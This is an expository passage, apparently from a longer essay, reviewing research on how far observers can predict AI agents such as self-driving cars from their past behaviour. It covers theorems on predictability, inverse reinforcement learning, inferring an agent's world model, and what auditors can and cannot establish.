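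There are two good reasons to depart from the formula. If a company finds the fault and fixes it, an old failure is weaker evidence about the next trip. If the fault affects every car in the fleet in the same situation, as with the towed pickup in Phoenix, someone who meets that situation again should expect another failure, even after many successful ordinary trips. Passengers usually don't know why the car failed, so they can't tell whether either reason applies.

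A surprising action can also be a reason to trust an agent more. In one of Gyevnar and colleagues' animations, a car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then comes out from behind a truck. A passenger who hadn't seen the ball would have wrongly forecast that the car would drive on. But she would learn from the braking that the car responds to signs of danger she missed, so she should trust it more. If the car braked just as sharply for a shadow, she would have a reason to trust it less. An experimenter who measured only her surprise, or her trust straight after the braking, couldn't tell whether she had drawn the right conclusion about the car.

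### When the car can talk

Feng is mainly concerned that a car that talks with its driver changes the behaviour it is trying to interpret. In one of her examples, a car approaching unfamiliar roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. He glances at the road and says "I'm ready". The car now has to forecast whether he can take over, and each is opaque to the other. The glance could mean that he has understood the roadworks, or only that he did what the car asked. A system trained on drivers who looked up without being asked might overestimate what he knows.

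The car could ask him which lane is open, which would be a better test. But at 30 metres a second, the car travels 90 metres during a three-second exchange. Feng says that nobody has settled when a car should ask, help or stay silent, or how much evidence it needs before it hands over control. Some evidence suggests that conversation affects how sleepy drivers feel and how engaged they look, but there is no evidence yet that it makes them better at taking over.

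It's also unclear whether trust in one ability spreads to another. A car that gives good restaurant directions and chats pleasantly might lead its owner to rely on its driving, though neither is evidence that it drives well. Feng treats this as a possibility to investigate. She also raises the possibility that, after a bad manoeuvre, a successful conversation could restore people's willingness to use the car before its driving has improved. If so, the car's apology would restore trust that ought to depend on the 201 uneventful trips.

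To test this, Feng suggests varying the quality of a car's advice separately from the quality of its driving, while presenting both in much the same way. Researchers would then observe what people later delegate to the car, how closely they monitor it and how they respond to its limits. She considers this behaviour stronger evidence than favourable ratings. If better advice alone made people watch the road less, their trust in the driving would be unwarranted.

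Feng wants studies that follow people through repeated use, failures and software updates rather than through a single session. These studies would also check whether drivers notice when the car's abilities have changed. An update can suddenly make the owner's expectations outdated. If the car stores a record of how much help the owner used to need, its predictions about her may be outdated too.

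## How far past behaviour can determine future behaviour

An observer's forecasts of an agent can fail when the agent's surroundings change, even if nobody updates its software. Knowing the agent's goal doesn't always prevent this, even though the goal still applies in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve, and has unlimited recordings of it, often still can't tell what it will do in a new situation, because she doesn't know what it expects to happen there.

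### What the observer knows

In Bellot and colleagues' theory, the agent acts as if it had an internal world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules for how its surroundings work, and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to those rules. They make no claim about what is really inside the agent.

They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each action in the environment where the observer has watched it. This is plausible for a system that learned there by trial and error. The observer knows those probabilities too, because she has seen the results of every action many times, but she doesn't know the rules that produce them, either in the world or in the agent's model.

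Something outside the agent then fixes one of the conditions, and the agent knows about the change. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action because that action would be a mistake under every internal model that fits her observations. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all the actions but one. The two are equivalent for an agent with only two options, but for a car with ten, weak predictability might mean only that she can rule out reversing.

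### Two models that fit the same records

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure, either level 0 or level 1, also affects the disease. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways the records don't show. Among patients at level 1, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half.

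Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The obvious forecast is that it will choose treatment 1. But the system could have either of these internal models:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Treatments that work without the second drug | With it, under model A | With it, under model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
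| 2 | Level 0 | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | Level 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Both models match the records exactly. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 without the second drug, so adding it changes nothing for them. For the other patients, the records cover only responses at level 0, so the models can differ about responses at level 1.

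Under model A, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 cures 20%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Under model B, treatment 0 cures 80% and treatment 1 cures 40%, so it chooses treatment 0. At least one model is wrong about the world, but nothing in the system's experience would have corrected it, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

### How familiar the new condition has to be

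The paper's first theorem generalises this. For each action, the observer calculates the lowest and highest average utility it could have under any model that fits her observations. She can rule out an action if and only if its highest possible utility is below another action's lowest. Whenever this test fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit everything she has seen but rank the actions in opposite orders.

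The theorem is simplest when there are two options that either succeed or fail. Let z be the condition that something is about to fix. Where z already held, the observer knows how each option turned out. Everywhere else she has to allow for the worst case, in which option 1 always fails and option 0 always succeeds. Option 1 therefore succeeds at least P₁(z, success) of the time, and option 0 at most 1 − P₀(z, failure). She can rule out option 0 if

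P₁(z, success) + P₀(z, failure) > 1

Here P₁(z, success) is the share of all observations of option 1 in which z held and the option succeeded, and P₀(z, failure) is the share of all observations of option 0 in which z held and the option failed. In the medical example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so treatment 0 stays on the list.

Suppose a car can brake early or late for a stop line, and z is a wet road. On wet roads, braking early succeeded 90% of the time and braking late failed 40% of the time. A street-cleaning lorry now wets the road on a sunny day. If the road was wet in 95% of the observations, the sum is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 1.235, and the observer can rule out late braking. If it was wet in only 60% of them, the sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.78, and she can't rule it out, even though the success rates on wet roads are the same in both cases.

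With these success rates, the road needs to have been wet in more than 77% of the observations. Even if early braking had always worked on wet roads and late braking had always failed, that share would still have to be above 50%. This requirement is hard to meet because the conditions that worry pedestrians and auditors are usually rare.

Even this many recordings of wet roads aren't enough, because the roads were wet from rain, which also affects visibility, traffic and how people walk. The observer could use the recordings to work out the car's choice on another ordinary rainy day. On the sunny day, she can't rule out that the car's model implies that water makes late braking work perfectly in sunshine. It would be strange for a car to have learned this, but no recording contradicts it.

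### Relaxing the assumptions

These assumptions make the observer's task easier, and Bellot and colleagues calculate the effect of relaxing them in the medical example. For each treatment, the table shows the most by which the system could consider its success rate lower than the other's. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the figure for treatment 1 fell below zero, and vice versa.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 worse by at most | Treatment 0 worse by at most |
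|---|---|---|
| The system's model is exactly right about the records | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The model's probabilities are slightly wrong (a total difference of up to 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded cures | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| The new patients are older, and 90% of them have level 1 blood pressure instead of 40% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Something has changed, but nobody knows how | 1.00 | 1.00 |

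The last row holds for any agent and any set of observations. If the agent knows only that some part of its environment now works differently, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. The row for older patients shows that knowing how common each blood-pressure level is in the new group helps a little. The limit in that row is also cautious, so the system may be more predictable than the limit suggests.

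The row about the system's own idea of health covers an agent that has learned to pursue something slightly different from what the observer measures. With the formula for this case, the observer can never rule out a treatment, however good the records are, because the system might also count every patient the treatment failed as cured. To rule one out, the observer would also need to assume that the system recognises most failures. If it recognised at least 90% of cures and at least 90% of failures, the sum in the braking example would be at least 0.9 × 1.235, or 1.11, which is still enough to rule out late braking.

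An agent may also fail to notice small differences between its options. If it reliably prefers the better option only when the gap is more than 0.1, the sum has to exceed 1.1 instead of 1.

The observer can predict more if she also knows that no hidden factor affects both the wetness of the road and the success of braking, and that the car's model reflects this. She can then treat water from a lorry like rain and compare the success rates on wet roads directly, 90% against 60%, however rarely the road was wet. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind, which takes one other recorded factor into account, also narrows the range of possibilities.

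Some of the paper's remaining assumptions fit cars badly. Its models have no feedback, but a car may slow because a pedestrian steps out, and the pedestrian may step out because the car slows. The paper also assumes that the observer has seen the agent try every option in every kind of situation, but someone watching a car that always stops at red lights never sees what happens when it doesn't stop.

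### Harm and fairness as the agent sees them

An auditor may want to know whether an agent's own model implied that its actions were harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues find that the agent's behaviour provides some evidence about harm but no useful evidence about one common definition of fairness.

On that definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well if she had belonged to a different group. Suppose an agent's decisions turn out well for 70% of the people in one group. Its model might imply that, if the same people had belonged to another group, the decisions would have turned out well for all of them, none of them, or any share in between. An observer can therefore never establish from the agent's behaviour that it is unfair according to its own model, or that it is even close to fair. Under a different definition, fairness depends on how the result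 would change if only the person's group changed and everything else about her stayed fixed. The agent's behaviour does limit what that change could be.

In the paper, an action harms someone if it doesn't work for her and the default would have. Suppose the default works for 80% of people and the agent's chosen action works for 70%. The action then harms at least 10% of people and at most 30%, since it fails for only 30%. The harm implied by a grounded agent's model must also fall within those limits. (The formula printed in the paper seems to contain an error, since it gives the maximum possible harm when both actions always work.) An observer can't find the exact figure, but she can sometimes show that the agent's model implied some harm. The paper's introduction is therefore too pessimistic in grouping harm with fairness as something that nobody can infer from behaviour.

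### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues assume the observer knows the agent's goal. In practice she usually has to infer it, and older results show that behaviour doesn't determine the goal either. Ng and Russell described the whole set of reward functions that would make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even if the observer has perfect information about the agent's optimal behaviour.

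A car may give way at every crosswalk because its reward penalises endangering people, or because it penalises breaking right-of-way rules. If everyone in the recordings of its driving crosses at crosswalks, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, but they could lead to different behaviour when someone crosses elsewhere. Recordings from more varied streets would help to tell the two rewards apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work showing that an observer can reduce this ambiguity by combining information from several environments.

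Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help if the observer is also unsure how rational it is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The crosswalk car might have the goal of protecting pedestrians and plan well. It might have no goal and follow a fixed routine. Or it might have the goal of endangering pedestrians but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would achieve this. All three descriptions fit the car's behaviour perfectly. The first and third also predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, because reversing both the goal and the planning leaves the behaviour unchanged.

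Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific approach to this kind of problem, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. The fixed routine is among the simplest descriptions because it contains only the behaviour itself, and the villain is about as simple as the protector. To prefer the protector, an observer has to assume something that observation can't establish, such as that agents don't systematically do the opposite of what they want.

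Ambiguity about an agent's goals matters less when the aim is only to forecast its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy and can predict its actions perfectly. If a car that aims to protect pedestrians and a car that aims to harm them always drive the same way, a pedestrian is equally safe in front of either. The ambiguity matters to someone who trusts the car because she thinks it aims to protect her, or who wants to build a second machine that pursues the same goal more competently.

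Inverse planning avoids these problems by making assumptions about how efficiently drivers act and what goals they might have. Those assumptions are usually sensible, but an observer can't confirm them just by watching the same drivers for longer.

### Testing instead of watching

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings can learn much more than one who only watches. Bellot and colleagues' second theorem covers agents observed in several environments, including ones where testers fixed some of the conditions. They prove that adding another environment never loosens the limits and can tighten them.

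Suppose the observer wants to predict how the car will brake when a lorry wets the road and a power cut turns off the streetlights. The road was both wet and dark in 5% of ordinary drives. With the same success rates as before, the sum is 1.3 × 0.05, or 0.065, which is too low to rule out late braking. Testers then wet the road themselves and run a series of drives, 80% of them in the dark. Within those tests the sum is 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04, so she can rule out late braking, provided the car's model is also accurate about the tests. A more direct test of the medical system would be to give it simulated patients on the second drug and see which treatment it recommends.

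Another approach is to vary the agent's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) infer an agent's model of the world from its behaviour and a known goal, whereas inverse planning infers an unknown goal. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Its choice shows which option it considers more likely to succeed. By offering many such choices, an observer can work out the probabilities that the robot's behaviour implies.

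The accuracy of this method depends on how long a series of sub-goals the agent can handle. If P is the true probability of some result of an action, n is the greatest number of sub-goals, and δ is how far the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles 201 sub-goals as well as possible, the estimate of a 50% probability is within 5 percentage points of the true value. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the margin grows to about 7 points. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the estimate is within about 1 point, so the agent's policy might treat the event as impossible. A very competent agent can therefore still be badly wrong about rare events, such as a tyre bursting. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at achieving immediate results, one can learn nothing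 about its world model from its choices.

The method also requires an agent that can see its whole environment, behaves deterministically and accepts any goal the observer gives it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the first two restrictions. A developer could set goals for its own agent, and a regulator might require the developer to let others do so, but a pedestrian can't set goals for a passing autonomous car.

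*World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies agents that are competent at only some of the goals they could reach, which is more realistic than assuming competence at all of them. It proves that an observer of such an agent can recover a model that accounts for the agent's behaviour but differs from how the world works. To check a particular cause and effect, the observer needs what the paper calls external probes. The paper also argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at bottlenecks, the steps on which success depends, so their behaviour is likely to be most informative there.

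### When partial predictions are enough

Safety often doesn't require a full forecast. Bellot and colleagues point out that weak predictability, where the observer can rule out an action, is an important guarantee if that action is the unsafe one. An auditor with a long list of possible actions could therefore check only the few that would hurt someone. This is still demanding, because she has to be able to rule out each of those actions in the condition that worries her, and that condition has to have been common in the recordings.

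The theorem also counts a model as ruled out only if the data contradict it, so the model in which water improves late braking in sunshine remains possible. A forecaster who works with probabilities can give that model very little weight and predict with 99% confidence that the car will brake early. Her forecast may well be right, but her confidence comes from her assumptions about what cars learn, and she can't test those assumptions with more recordings of rainy days.

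An operator can also keep the agent out of unfamiliar conditions. A taxi company might run its driverless cars only in one district and suspend service in storms, so that they mostly meet conditions like those observers have already recorded. In terms of the theorem, this raises the share of observations in which the relevant condition held. This approach works for conditions the operator can foresee. Uber's test car in Tempe was on a familiar street when it encountered an unfamiliar situation, a person pushing a bicycle across the road between crosswalks.

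Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage developers to design agents around explicit world models, or to find ways of reading the models that agents have learned. An auditor could then look up what the medical system expects the second drug to do, and would no longer have to rely on the system's behaviour alone.
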